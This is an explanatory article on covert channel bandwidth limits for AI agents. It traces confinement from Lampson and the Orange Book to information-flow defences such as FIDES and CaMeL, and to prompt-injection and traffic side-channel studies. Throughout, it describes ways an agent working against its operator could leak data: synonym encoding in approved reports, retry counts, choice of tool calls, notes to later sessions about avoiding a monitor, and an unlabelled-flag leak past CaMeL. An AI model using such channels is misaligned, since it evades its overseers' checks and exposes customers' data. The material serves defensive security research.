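# Covert Channel Bandwidth Limits for AI Agents

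## The confinement problem and the agents it is now applied to

A covert channel is a path by which a program passes information against the rules of its computer system. For example, the program might fill a disk, lock a file or slow its own work, and a second program that observes the change can read it as a signal. In the 1980s the United States government began to evaluate high-security computers partly on these channels. Developers had to search for them, work out how many bits per second each could carry, and document what they had done to slow them. AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools over many steps, raise the same worry because they often have access to both private data and an outside connection.

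### A customer, a service and its owner

The confinement problem goes back to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which describes a customer who gives private data to a program, the service, and gets back a result. The service belongs to someone else, who must not learn the data but has to receive a bill, and the service can hide the data in that bill.

A service that processes a customer's data can harm the customer in two ways. It can do the work badly, but then the customer has the wrong answers as evidence and can ask for a refund. It can also leak the data, usually without leaving any sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He posed it for an arbitrary program, which may fail when it tries to escape confinement but must not get data out.

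The core of the note is a list of ways a service can leak data to its owner. A service with memory can store the data and hand it over when the owner next calls. It can write a file in the owner's directory, create a temporary file that the owner reads before the job ends, or send a message to a program the owner controls. The bill can also carry data. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted format would limit this to "a few bits or tens of bits", though getting to zero takes much stronger measures.

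File locks are a less obvious route, and they let a service transmit data even when the customer has given it only permission to read. Some systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another has it open for reading. The service can send one bit by either opening one of the owner's files or leaving it closed, and the owner's program finds out which by trying to open the same file for writing. Lampson wrote out a full protocol with three files, one for the data and two as clocks. The service sets the data file and then its own clock. The owner's program reads the bit and sets the other clock. The service then clears its clock, and the owner's program does the same before the next bit.

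The service can also vary how much it computes relative to how often it uses the disk, while a program running alongside watches the machine's performance change. This signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a good encoding still gets the information through reliably as long as the service has any effect on the machine's performance, though the data rate may be very low.

He sorted all these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, a term he used only for paths not intended for information transfer at all, such as the load on the machine. The term now also covers misuse of storage, and a path that the rules allow, like the bill, is called a permitted channel even when it has hidden content.

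Lampson's remedies start from the rule that a confined program must keep no memory between calls. If it also calls no other program, it cannot leak, but he thought this "total isolation" quite impractical, since even a program's implicit calls to the operating system can carry a signal. A weaker rule lets the service call other programs if the customer trusts or also confines them. For the bill and the machine load, he proposed masking, in which the customer determines what goes into the channel. Masking the bill works like a purchase order, in which the vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the total, and the vendor can refuse the job, though Lampson admitted that letting the customer set the bill sounds absurd at first. For the machine load, the operating system has to enforce the customer's specification, perhaps by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk accesses.

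Enforcement of this kind can take substantial resources. In one sentence of the note, Lampson suggests a less demanding alternative for customers who will accept some leakage, which is to bound the capacity of the covert channels. Later bandwidth limits follow this basic approach. Somebody must still find the channels first, and Lampson saw little prospect of a rigorous way to identify every one in a system of even moderate complexity.

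### Bits, entropy and capacity

The measure of such a leak comes from communications engineering. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treats communication as the problem of reproducing at one place a message selected at another. The measure depends on how many messages the sender might have selected and how likely each was.

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose a service can send any of eight equally likely messages. Three yes-or-no answers pick out the right one (which half of the list, which half of that half, which of the last two), so the message carries 3 bits, and log₂ 8 = 3. Entropy extends this count to messages with unequal probabilities:

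H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of message i. With eight messages at 1/8 each, the sum is 3 bits. If one message has probability 1/2 and the other seven are equally likely, the sum is about 2.4 bits, because the receiver can partly predict the message. A message that never varies has zero entropy, whatever its length.

Entropy describes a source of messages. Capacity describes a path: it is the highest rate at which the path can carry information with negligible error, when the sender uses it as well as possible. In symbols,

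C = max [H(X) − H(X|Y)]

where X is what the sender puts in, Y is what the receiver observes, and H(X|Y) is the receiver's remaining uncertainty about X after seeing Y. The maximum runs over all the ways the sender could distribute its inputs.

For example, if Lampson's bill can show any of eight amounts and reaches the owner intact, its capacity is 3 bits. If the customer rounds the amounts so that neighboring pairs become identical, the owner can distinguish only four, and the capacity drops to 2 bits. At one bill a day, a 128-bit encryption key would take 43 days to leak in the first case and 64 in the second. The answer to a yes-or-no question takes one bill in either case. Lampson's "tens of bits" can also convey a lot, since 30 bits are enough to single out one record among a billion.

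### Multilevel computers and the Orange Book

Lampson wrote about commercial software, but the military turned his problem into a requirement. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces the demand to two parts of the Air Force. By 1970 the Military Airlift Command, whose cargo and passenger flights were mostly unclassified, wanted to handle its occasional classified missions on mainframes that people without security clearance also used. The Air Force Data Service Center in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearance to write models that analysts would then run on Top Secret data. The second request closely resembles Lampson's problem, in which the author of a borrowed program is not allowed to see the data it processes.

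A multilevel system is a computer that holds data at several classification levels and serves users with different clearances. Around 1970 a Defense Science Board task force reported that such a system could not be made safe enough to admit uncleared users with existing technology. In response, a panel of experts proposed the reference monitor in 1972, a mechanism that checks every access to data, protects itself from tampering, and is small enough to analyze completely.

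These ideas ended up in the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book. The Department's computer security center had issued a first version in August 1983, and the 1985 text, which made a few changes, became a military standard. It centers on the trusted computing base, which is the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. Nibaldi's *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (1979) had used the term for the access controls of an operating system. Nobody has to trust anything outside the trusted computing base, but everything inside it needs scrutiny, and confidence falls as the amount of code grows.

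The policy is mandatory, meaning that the system enforces it and users and their programs cannot waive it. A program may read data at or below its own security level and write data only at or above it. The restriction on writing is aimed at software, since a user with Top Secret clearance presumably knows not to paste secrets into an unclassified file. A Trojan horse is a program that does something useful while hidden functions in it abuse the permissions of whoever runs it, for example by making an extra copy of a sensitive file for the program's author. The restriction on writing stops the program from putting that copy where its author can read it. The Department of Defense also calls this restriction the "Confinement Property".

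Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, explains why covert channels become an issue only under a mandatory access policy. Where users decide who may read their files, a Trojan horse can give the data away through ordinary requests, and the operating system cannot tell that the user did not want this. The Trojan horse has no need for a covert channel, such as one based on file locks, until a mandatory policy blocks the ordinary routes. Gligor assumes a Trojan horse is present because requiring that every application that might contain one be verified would be impractical.

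The link to Lampson was explicit by 1975. In Lipner, in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*|

Lipner's comment on the confinement problem already discusses it together with the military rules. Lipner argued that an operating system enforces confinement for storage if it stops borrowed programs from writing to storage in violation of a formal policy, but that signals that depend on the perception of time need a separate scheme. He named two rules that would work for storage, the restriction on writing and a "high water mark" rule that gives each new file the classification of the most secret file its creator has read. Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, replied that the high water mark can introduce a new channel while it closes others. The label on a new file depends on what the program has read, so anyone who can observe the label may learn something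 about what the program read.

The Department of Defense's Orange Book defined seven security classes, which were, from lowest to highest, D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. Mandatory access control was required from B1 up, and covert channel analysis from B2 up. For B2, developers had to search thoroughly for covert storage channels, in which one program changes a stored value and another reads it, and determine the maximum bandwidth of each by measurement or engineering estimate. B3 extended the search to all covert channels, including those that work through timing. A1 added no security features to B3, but developers had to use formal analysis to find covert channels, with informal methods allowed for timing channels, and justify every channel that remained. Under a guideline in the same document, bandwidths below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings, and those above 100 bits per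 second were considered high.

The classes were explicitly for standalone computers, according to *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a retrospective by Schaefer, one of the contributors. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) likewise criticized the criteria for offering little on networked systems, where agents do most of their work.

### An agent deployment in Lampson's terms

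A language model takes in text and produces text. An operator turns it into an agent by adding a program that sends the model a task, reads the reply, carries out any action specified in the reply, and returns the result to the model for the next step. The actions go through tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Commands usually run in a sandbox, a walled-off computing environment with limited access to files and the network. Many deployments also keep logs of the agent's actions and a memory that lasts between sessions, and run other copies of the same model on related tasks.

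A company might ask an agent to find a fault in its payment system. The agent reads customer records to reproduce the fault, then submits a correction to a code repository that outside contractors can see. The records must stay inside the company but the correction has to go out, so the correction could leak customer data, as the bill could in the original confinement problem.

| Part of the deployment | Role in the example | Counterpart in Lampson's note |
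| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Supplies the task and the records | Customer |
| Model | Chooses each action | Service |
| Surrounding program and sandbox | Carry out actions and restrict access | Operating system, which the customer must trust |
| Tools | Run code, search, send messages | Other programs that the service calls |
| Memory | Keeps notes for later sessions | Storage that a confined program should not have |
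| Logs | Record the work for reviewers | Storage, or a second bill if outsiders receive them |
| Submitted correction | Leaves the company | Bill |
| Other copies of the model | Work on neighboring tasks | Owner's programs, if the policy denies them the records |

The owner is the hardest of Lampson's roles to identify for an AI agent. In Lampson's account, the owner supplies the service and waits for the leaked data. With an agent, the receiver might be an outsider who planted instructions in a web page, or a contractor who reads the repository. It might also be another copy of the model, or the same model in a later session, with no human recipient.

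Several of Lampson's remedies also fit agents badly. Operators give agents memory and tools because the work needs them, which rules out both the memoryless program and total isolation. Masking would require the operator to determine the correction in advance, and an operator who could do that would have little use for the agent. Gligor also excludes channels that only system administrators can exploit, because administrators must be trustworthy anyway and have easier ways to leak. An agent with an administrator's credentials falls under the same exemption, even though no one has established that it is trustworthy.

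*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies Lampson's setting to language model agents and starts from a customer who can check only that a bill looks roughly plausible. The only guarantee she can still get is an upper limit on the leak, equal to the channel's estimated capacity per message multiplied by the number of messages. In the payment example, if each correction could hide 20 bits and 50 are submitted, the limit is 1,000 bits.

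A ceiling of this kind is appealing for AI control, the design of safeguards meant to hold even if the model works against its operators, because it is a property of the channel and does not depend on guessing the model's intentions correctly. It is less clear whether the ceiling can serve as a design target. Operators would have to find the paths out of a deployment, calculate how much each could carry, and bring the rate below a figure chosen in advance. They would also need a reason to think that a leak below that figure is tolerable. Schroeder de Witt disputes that it is tolerable for agents that can choose the most damaging bits to send.

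## What makes a channel covert

The Orange Book, in its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, defines a covert channel as any communication channel that a process (a running program) can exploit to "transfer information in a manner that violates the system's security policy". The definition covers signals in stored values and in timing, but either kind is covert only if it violates the policy. On a computer where two programs may exchange messages freely, a file lock that one uses to signal to the other is not a covert channel.

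### One flow under two policies

Gligor uses two programs to show that whether a channel is covert depends on the security policy. A separation policy forbids any information flow between them, so a signal in either direction uses a covert channel. A multilevel policy lets one program send messages to the other if the receiver's security level is at least as high as the sender's, so some paths that are covert under the separation policy are authorized under the multilevel one.

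Whether a channel between agents is covert also depends on the policy. Suppose a company runs two copies of an agent, one that repairs the payment system and sees customer records, and one that writes public documentation. If the company forbids all contact, either copy breaks the rule by toggling a lock that the other can observe. If the company lets the documentation copy send questions to the payment copy, only signals in the opposite direction are still covert. The company therefore has to settle its policy before anyone can list or measure the covert channels. Relaxing the policy can shorten the list, but Gligor warns that some covert channels exist under every mandatory policy.

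Whether a covert channel exists also depends on how a system implements its policy. UNIX returns an error when a program tries to delete a directory that still has files in it. If a Secret directory is inside an Unclassified one, a Secret program can send one bit by adding or removing a file. An Unclassified program reads the bit by trying to delete the directory and checking for an error. Multics, an older operating system, let users delete such directories with their contents, so it did not have this channel. Gligor notes that UNIX could not close the channel without changing behavior that existing programs may rely on.

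### Side channels, subliminal channels and hidden content

A side channel is an unintended leak that an observer exploits without a cooperating sender. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe a loop that requests a web page a secret number of times, so anyone with the access log can learn the number by counting the requests. They class this as a side channel, which fits if the loop's author didn't intend the leak. The same loop is a covert channel if a model wrote it to send the number.

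An operator who sees only the log cannot tell whether a leak was deliberate or accidental. The distinction matters less for a bandwidth limit, because capacity is calculated for a sender who makes the best possible use of the path, and an accidental leak through the same path cannot carry more.

A subliminal channel hides a message inside another message that outsiders may read. Gustavus Simmons described the idea in the 1980s and found such channels in digital signatures. Some signature schemes call for a random number, and the signer can pick one that encodes a message without causing the signature to fail verification. Ordinary prose can also carry a hidden message. For example, two parties can agree that a sentence with an even number of words means 0 and one with an odd number means 1.

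Subliminal channels are a special case of hiding content in a permitted message, as in Lampson's example of a program that encodes a customer's data in its bill. Closing unauthorized paths does not stop them because they use a path the policy allows.

| Term | Does the policy allow the path? | Does the sender cooperate? | Example with an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covert channel | No | Yes | Locking a shared file in a pattern that another program observes |
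| Side channel | Usually nobody considered it | No | Reply times that happen to depend on a private record |
| Subliminal channel | Yes | Yes | A message in the random part of a digital signature |
| Other hidden content | Yes | Yes | A choice between synonyms in a report |

### An agent that may email anyone

If a channel is covert only when it violates a policy, a sufficiently permissive policy has no covert channels. Gligor therefore argues that covert channels are irrelevant under a discretionary policy, where users decide who may have their data and a Trojan horse can leak it through ordinary requests. Developers can restrict what particular programs do, but Gligor sees no general way to restrict programs without a mandatory policy. Discretionary controls still protect users from one another if their software is free of Trojan horses.

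Suppose an operator gives an agent customer records and an email account that can send to any address. The operator also slows every file lock and shared counter on the machine until none carries more than 1 bit per second. A single 10-kilobyte email carries 80,000 bits, which would take about 22 hours to send through one of the slowed locks. An agent that wanted to leak the records could just email them, so limiting the covert channels does not protect the records as long as the agent has that email permission.

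Web access raises the same problem less visibly. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that fetching a public page is normally harmless unless the address contains confidential data. A fixed list of allowed sites is either insecure or too restrictive, because it doesn't account for what the agent has read.

Many operators have the user approve each risky action instead. This is still a discretionary control, since the user can approve anything. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic as reporting that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve about 93 percent of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate.

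A stricter policy has to distinguish between reading and sending. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) argues that an agent with many tools can be allowed to read a document without being allowed to send it, and that having a tool does not determine what the agent may do with it.

### Labels and checks on tool calls

Information-flow control can impose a mandatory policy on an agent. The system labels each piece of data, passes the label on to anything the agent derives from that data, and checks the labels before an action takes effect. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, FIDES.

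A confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the label of the result is the intersection of the two sets. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. With a language model, nobody can trace precisely which parts of the input shaped the output, so the basic form of the method gives each reply the combined label of everything in the model's context, the text the model works from.

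Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the policy and stops the call if they conflict. One rule that Costa and colleagues propose lets data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Another lets the agent take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision.

The rule on recipients would make it hard for the payment agent to submit its correction to a repository that outside contractors can see. Once customer records enter the agent's context, everything it writes carries their label, and the check blocks the submission even if the correction contains no customer data. FIDES can reduce this problem by keeping restricted data in variables outside the context. The model can pass a variable to a tool by name without seeing the contents, or have a second, quarantined model with no tools process the contents. Costa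 and colleagues hid only untrusted data this way in their experiments, so the results provide little evidence about hiding confidential data.

The tests of FIDES used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, travel, banking and chat. The attacks are prompt injections, instructions that an outsider plants in data the agent will read. Without policy checks, a conventional agent using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, carried out 152 injected attacks. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against any of the agent designs. The checks also blocked a lot of legitimate work. The conventional agent's completion rate on banking tasks fell from 98.8 to 37.5 percent, while FIDES completed 52.5 percent under the same checks.

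*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which takes a related approach. A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. A policy then allows or denies each tool call based on those tags.

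*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. An attacker could have written that email, so the address counts as untrusted too. If the address is not on a list of known addresses, the system can ask the user before it sends anything.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. They also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished but completed only 37.5 percent of the tasks, about half its rate without them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in a version of AgentDojo where several agents work together. Attack success averaged 12.9 percent across five models without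 CaMeL and 0.2 percent with it. They set no data policies, so this result measures the benefit of keeping untrusted text away from the planner, not the effect of rules on who may read what.

All of these experiments involve an outsider who tries to hijack the agent, and Costa and colleagues assume that the model itself is trustworthy. Research on AI control does not make that assumption. The checks should still work fairly well without it, because ordinary code carries them out whether or not the model is trustworthy. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence for this with Flowsh, a command line for agents that applies the same kind of labels. No attack in their tests succeeded, even when they let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote after an injection.

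### What the checks leave open

Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee called explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of confidential data to places where outsiders can read it. However, an observer who sees the agent's tool calls may still learn something from which calls it makes and in what order. Their model does not cover timing or the length of network packets.

A stronger standard, noninterference, requires that confidential data make no difference to anything outsiders can observe. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, since an agent that had read anything confidential could hardly use any tool with publicly visible effects. They describe the leak that remains without it as limited. That seems reasonable for a model that picks its tools to get the work done, but much less so for one that picks them to send a message. Such a model could send up to 3 bits per call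 if it can choose freely among eight harmless tools.

*PolicySniff* (2026) summarizes several indirect leaks that CaMeL's designers considered. A program can leak a secret by making an outside request only when the secret meets some condition, by raising an error that changes its later visible actions, or by using a clock to signal. CaMeL's strict mode deals with the first two by tracking what depends on the condition, and its interpreter gives programs no clock. Tallam and Miller's statement that CaMeL omits side channels is therefore too strong.

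Garby and colleagues found a leak that gets past CaMeL's tracking. In their example, a program starts with a flag set to "rich" and clears it only if the customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the clearing step never runs, so the interpreter never marks the flag as secret. The flag reveals that the balance is high but still has a public label, so the program can send an email that depends on it.

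The LLMbda system comes with a computer-checked proof of a form of noninterference that covers programs the model writes at runtime. The proof doesn't cover what can be learned from whether a program finishes, which can reveal about one bit per run. An operator who relied on the proof would still need to limit the number of runs.

### Forbidden flows that run inward

Integrity policies protect trusted programs and data from untrustworthy input by forbidding information flow from less trusted sources to more trusted ones. Gligor extends covert channel analysis to these policies because covert channels may bypass any policy that restricts information flow.

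One example is an accounts-payable program that prints checks. It runs at a high integrity level, but its code is untrusted and contains a Trojan horse. The policy lets the program send messages down to a process at a lower integrity level, and the Trojan horse uses one of these messages to start the exchange. The lower process then signals back through a covert channel, with the Trojan horse as the receiver. This lets an untrusted user influence which checks the company prints.

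For agents, the most familiar inward flow is prompt injection, which usually arrives through a path the operator allowed, such as an inbox. FIDES labels such data untrusted and can keep it from influencing consequential actions. Blocking that influence would rule out many useful tasks, such as creating a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting. Costa and colleagues therefore propose an exception based on how much information a value can carry. The quarantined model reads the email but may answer only yes or no, which limits the untrusted influence to 1 bit, so the policy allows the answer.

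This is a small bandwidth limit inside an information-flow policy, although Costa and colleagues did not use it in their evaluation. One weakness is that two yes-or-no answers together still have the label of a single yes-or-no answer, so the label does not record how many answers the agent has collected, and twenty of them can bring in 20 bits.

CaMeL leaves a similar opening because untrusted data cannot add steps to a plan but can affect which of the existing branches the program takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports tests on agents that operate a computer through its screen, in which an advertising banner imitated a cookie notice. A check against the page's underlying code caught the trick in static banners but missed it in HTML5 ones.

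Inward channels also matter if the agent itself is working against its operator, since it might be waiting for a signal from outside. That signal would not violate a policy that covers only confidentiality.

### Three borderline cases

Suppose an agent writes a report for a client and uses its choice of synonyms to encode another customer's account number, and a reviewer approves the report. If the policy's only rule is that approved reports may go to the client, the agent has broken no rule and there is no covert channel. If the policy forbids account numbers from reaching the client, the agent has broken it, but did so by hiding content in a channel that the company deliberately permitted.

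Label checks do little to stop this leak, because approving a report means releasing it despite what the agent has read. The reviewer can tell only that the report looks plausible, like the customer checking the bill in Schroeder de Witt's version of the confinement problem. A limit that covers locks and delays but not the wording of reports would therefore miss this leak, so the operator has to estimate the capacity of the text separately.

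A note that an agent leaves for a later copy of itself is harder to classify. If the operator provides memory so that sessions can share information, the note is an ordinary use of that memory. The note is a violation if the policy bars the later copy from having the information or forbids contact between sessions.

Flowsh handles part of this by storing labels with the files. A session that reads the note later, even in a new conversation, inherits its restrictions and cannot freely send confidential contents onward. This resembles the "high water mark" rule that Lipner discussed. But a note explaining how to avoid a monitor may contain nothing confidential, in which case a label that lists permitted readers would have no effect on it. To prohibit that note, the operator would need a rule about what information sessions may pass to each other.

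Retries come closest to the classic covert channel. Suppose an agent may request a page from an outside website and try again if the request fails. It can send the site's owner up to 3 bits by choosing how many attempts to make, from one to eight. The policy permits each request but forbids the owner from learning anything about the customer records, so if the number of attempts depends on those records, the agent is using a covert channel. Checking only the contents of each request would not block any of the attempts.

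Garby and colleagues identified a related problem in CaMeL's retry loop. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop that starts the next attempt runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. A program can extract the entire secret one bit at a time by repeating the attempt with different tests.

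## Storage channels and timing channels

An agent can encode a message in its number of retries, which the receiver can count, or in the pauses between requests, which the receiver needs a clock to measure. Computer security has long made roughly this distinction between storage channels and timing channels. In a storage channel, one program writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another program reads it. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of a resource, such as the processor, so that a second program observes a change in response time. Gligor keeps the two categories only for consistency with the Orange Book and sees no fundamental theoretical distinction between them.

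### A directory and a processor

In Gligor's UNIX example of a storage channel, a Secret program signals a bit by either leaving a Secret directory empty or putting something in it. An Unclassified program then tries to delete the directory. It is allowed to try because deletion changes the parent directory, which is Unclassified. If the directory contains anything, the deletion fails with an error, so the Unclassified program learns the bit even though it may not look inside. After a successful deletion, it has to create the directory again before the next bit.

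Gligor's main examples of timing channels come from processor scheduling. A single processor runs one program at a time, so the operating system gives each program a turn, called a quantum, which typically lasts 50 to 1,000 milliseconds. In one version, the sender runs for a short part of its turn to send a 0 and a longer part to send a 1, say 20 and 80 milliseconds, and the receiver measures how long it waits for the processor to tell them apart. In another version, the two programs agree on a series of moments in advance. The sender runs at each one to send a 1 or stays idle to send a 0, and the receiver can tell which happened because it cannot run while the sender is running.

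Storage and timing channels differ in how long the signal lasts. In a storage channel, a signal such as a file stays in the directory until somebody removes it, so the receiver can check for it at any time before then. In a timing channel, a signal such as a delay leaves nothing behind, so the receiver loses the bit if it doesn't notice the delay as it happens. Gligor therefore describes timing channels as essentially memoryless.

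### Synchronization and the shared clock

The receiver needs a signal that a new bit is ready, or it may read the same bit twice. The sender needs a signal that the receiver has finished reading, or it may overwrite the bit too early. Gligor therefore represents a covert channel as one variable for data and two for synchronization, like the three files in Lampson's protocol. The synchronization signals also carry information and may be impossible to distinguish from the data.

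A multilevel policy permits part of this exchange. An Unclassified receiver may send messages to a Secret sender, so it can confirm each bit openly, and only the sender's signals have to be covert. The sender can also build its "ready" signal into the data, much as network packets include formatting bits, though this slows the channel somewhat.

The two programs can use a shared clock instead of signals. Suppose the Secret program sets up the directory at the start of each minute and the Unclassified program tries to delete it thirty seconds later. Gligor would now class this as a timing channel because it relies on a common time reference, even though the bit is still stored in a directory. Conversely, a timing channel becomes a storage channel if the programs replace their agreed times with stored variables that mark when each bit is ready. Every timing channel also uses at least one stored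 value, although that value may last only a moment.

The movement of a disk arm is harder to classify. Suppose the arm serves requests in one direction until none remain and then turns around. The receiver has the arm move to cylinder 55, and the sender then requests either cylinder 53 or cylinder 57. Next, the receiver requests both 52 and 58. If the sender chose 57, the arm is heading up and reaches 58 first, and if it chose 53, the arm reaches 52 first. The receiver learns the bit from the order of the two replies, without measuring a duration.

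Gligor lists the disk-arm channel among the timing channels, but the bit is arguably stored in the arm's position and direction. Wray (1992) questioned the division between storage and timing channels because some channels have aspects of both. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, joked that the disk arm was either a timing channel with a storage exploitation or the other way around. A designer searching for one type can therefore find channels that also belong to the other, and labeling a channel does not settle how to deal with it.

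It is also hard to eliminate timing channels by hiding the clock. CaMeL's interpreter gives programs no clock, which helps as long as they have no substitute. On an ordinary computer, two programs can make their own clock from a counter in a shared file or memory segment.

### Noisy channels

A channel is noiseless if the receiver decodes every bit correctly with probability 1, whatever other programs do. The directory channel is noiseless because the directory is private to the two programs, so no other program can change the result. The processor channels are noisy because a third program may take the processor at the wrong moment and make a 0 look like a 1.

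A sender can add redundant bits that let the receiver correct errors caused by noise. This makes the channel reliable but slower. If the receiver can reply, it may only need to detect an error and ask for the bit again.

Proctor and Neumann (1992) concluded in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* that noise delays a leak but does not prevent it. In one of their examples, a channel appears to carry 1 bit per second but is so noisy that only a millionth of a bit per second is usable, so the answer to a yes-or-no question takes almost twelve days to leak. In another, the channel sends one bit about every seventeen minutes, and each bit has a 75 percent chance of being correct. By repeating the answer about 18 times over around five hours, the sender can give the receiver 99 percent confidence in it.

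Noise from other users is unreliable protection, because a machine that is busy in the afternoon may be nearly idle at night. Gligor's timing examples assume that the sender and receiver have the machine to themselves, which gives the highest rate the channel could reach. That assumption also seems right for an agent that can choose when to act.

### Channels in shared hardware

Some channels come from a particular design choice, while others come from sharing hardware at all. Gligor calls a channel fundamental if it appears in any operating system that enforces the policy. The processor channels are fundamental, and so is a channel in multiprocessor computers, where each instruction that refers to memory briefly locks part of the path to it. A receiver can time a standard set of these instructions and tell from a delay whether the sender is also using memory. Giving each processor its own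 cache, a small fast memory, reduces this contention but does not eliminate the channel, because both programs can fill their caches and compete for the shared path again.

The directory channel depends on a UNIX convention, so a redesign could remove it. Another channel arises when programs at different security levels draw memory from one pool. Giving each level a fixed share removes it, though this may reduce performance. Gligor recommended that developers justify keeping channels of this kind, for example by showing that a redesign would break existing software, and eliminate those they could not justify. This would have applied even at class B1, which did not require covert channel analysis, but B1 developers would not have had to handle fundamental channels.

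Proctor and Neumann objected to treating covert channels as inevitable. They traced the processor channel to dynamic allocation, in which the system gives processor time to whichever security level needs it. A program at a low level can then tell whether the higher levels are busy. Giving each level fixed time slots that the others cannot use removes this channel, but the processor sits idle whenever a level has nothing to do. Gligor also acknowledges that dividing a resource's time by security level can eliminate a timing channel. A channel is therefore fundamental only as long as programs at different levels compete for the same hardware, and designers have to decide how much efficiency to give up to prevent that competition.

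### What agents share

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include covert channels in the threat model for *AgenticOS*, a proposed operating system for agents. They assume that an attacker may have taken over the agent completely and could then signal through how often the agent makes calls, the size of its output, differences in timing, or whether an interface is present. The table below classifies the resources in a typical deployment. "Mixed" means that a resource has aspects of both types, as the disk arm does.

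| Shared resource | Type | Who usually controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files and directories | Storage | Operator, through the sandbox |
| Memory stores | Storage | Operator, or the vendor of the memory service |
| Caches | Mixed | Model provider for prompts, operator for its own tools |
| Task queues | Mixed | Operator |
| Order of outputs | Mixed | Whoever runs the software that releases them |
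| Length of outputs | Storage, or hidden content if the policy allows the output | The agent chooses it, and the operator can cap or pad it |
| Response time | Timing | Model provider for the model, operator for the tools |
| Shared processors | Timing | Cloud or model provider, unless the operator owns the hardware |

Two recent designs show how these resources need different treatment. *PerMIT* (2026) protects the long-term memory of agents. When a store of untrusted entries reaches its quota, *PerMIT* requires it to drop some of them silently, because a visible error would reveal that the store was full. Gligor describes an older channel of the same kind, in which a program learns from an error that the system's table of running programs is full. *PerMIT* closes its channel by restricting what the software may report, but it treats what an outside party could learn from response times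 as out of scope.

Caches are harder to classify because an observer detects the stored entry by how quickly a reply arrives. Many model providers save the work done on one prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, so the second reply starts sooner. A customer who shares the cache may be able to infer what someone else has asked. *Mirage* (2026) defends against this by delaying suspicious replies until they look as though the cache had not helped. Delaying only the first token (a word or piece of a word) is not enough, because the server keeps generating text during the delay. Replies to requests sent together can also leak information through their order, so *Mirage* holds them and releases them together. It does this only for traffic that looks like an attack, which spares ordinary users the wait but makes the defense depend on recognizing the attacker.

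### What an eavesdropper learns from encrypted replies

The size and timing of messages can reveal information even when nobody is trying to send any. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) studies an eavesdropper who can watch the encrypted traffic between a user and a language model, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. Most chat services stream their replies, sending tokens as the model produces them. Encryption hides the words but not their length, because the encrypted data is as long as the original plus a constant.

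McDonald and Bar Or tested whether this was enough to recognize one topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of a question about it with the help of a language model and sent each version to the model under test 100 times. For comparison, they asked 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. Small changes in spacing kept caches from affecting the results. They trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes of the encrypted records and the gaps between them, and tested the classifiers on versions of the question not used in training.

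They covered 28 models and scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure is high when a classifier finds most of the target conversations without raising many false alarms, and 100 percent is a perfect score. The best classifier scored above 97 percent for 17 of the models, and the lowest result was 71.2 percent for Amazon's Nova Lite. Classifiers usually scored higher using size than using timing. For Mistral Large, size alone gave 100 percent and timing alone gave at most 64.3 percent. The gap was much smaller for some other models, including GPT-4.1 nano on Microsoft's service, where size gave 91.0 percent and timing gave 85.4 percent.

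McDonald and Bar Or also projected how well an eavesdropper would do if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they estimated that the eavesdropper could identify 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the study, cautions that these figures are projections limited by the volume and variety of the data. That caution is warranted because the test used fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions. A classifier could raise no false alarms in the test and still raise several for each real target at the projected ratio. The evidence that the traffic reveals the topic is much stronger than the evidence that mass surveillance would work this well.

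They tested three defenses, reporting the main results for GPT-4o mini, which was both highly vulnerable and resistant to the defenses:

| Defense | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding random text to each streamed message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

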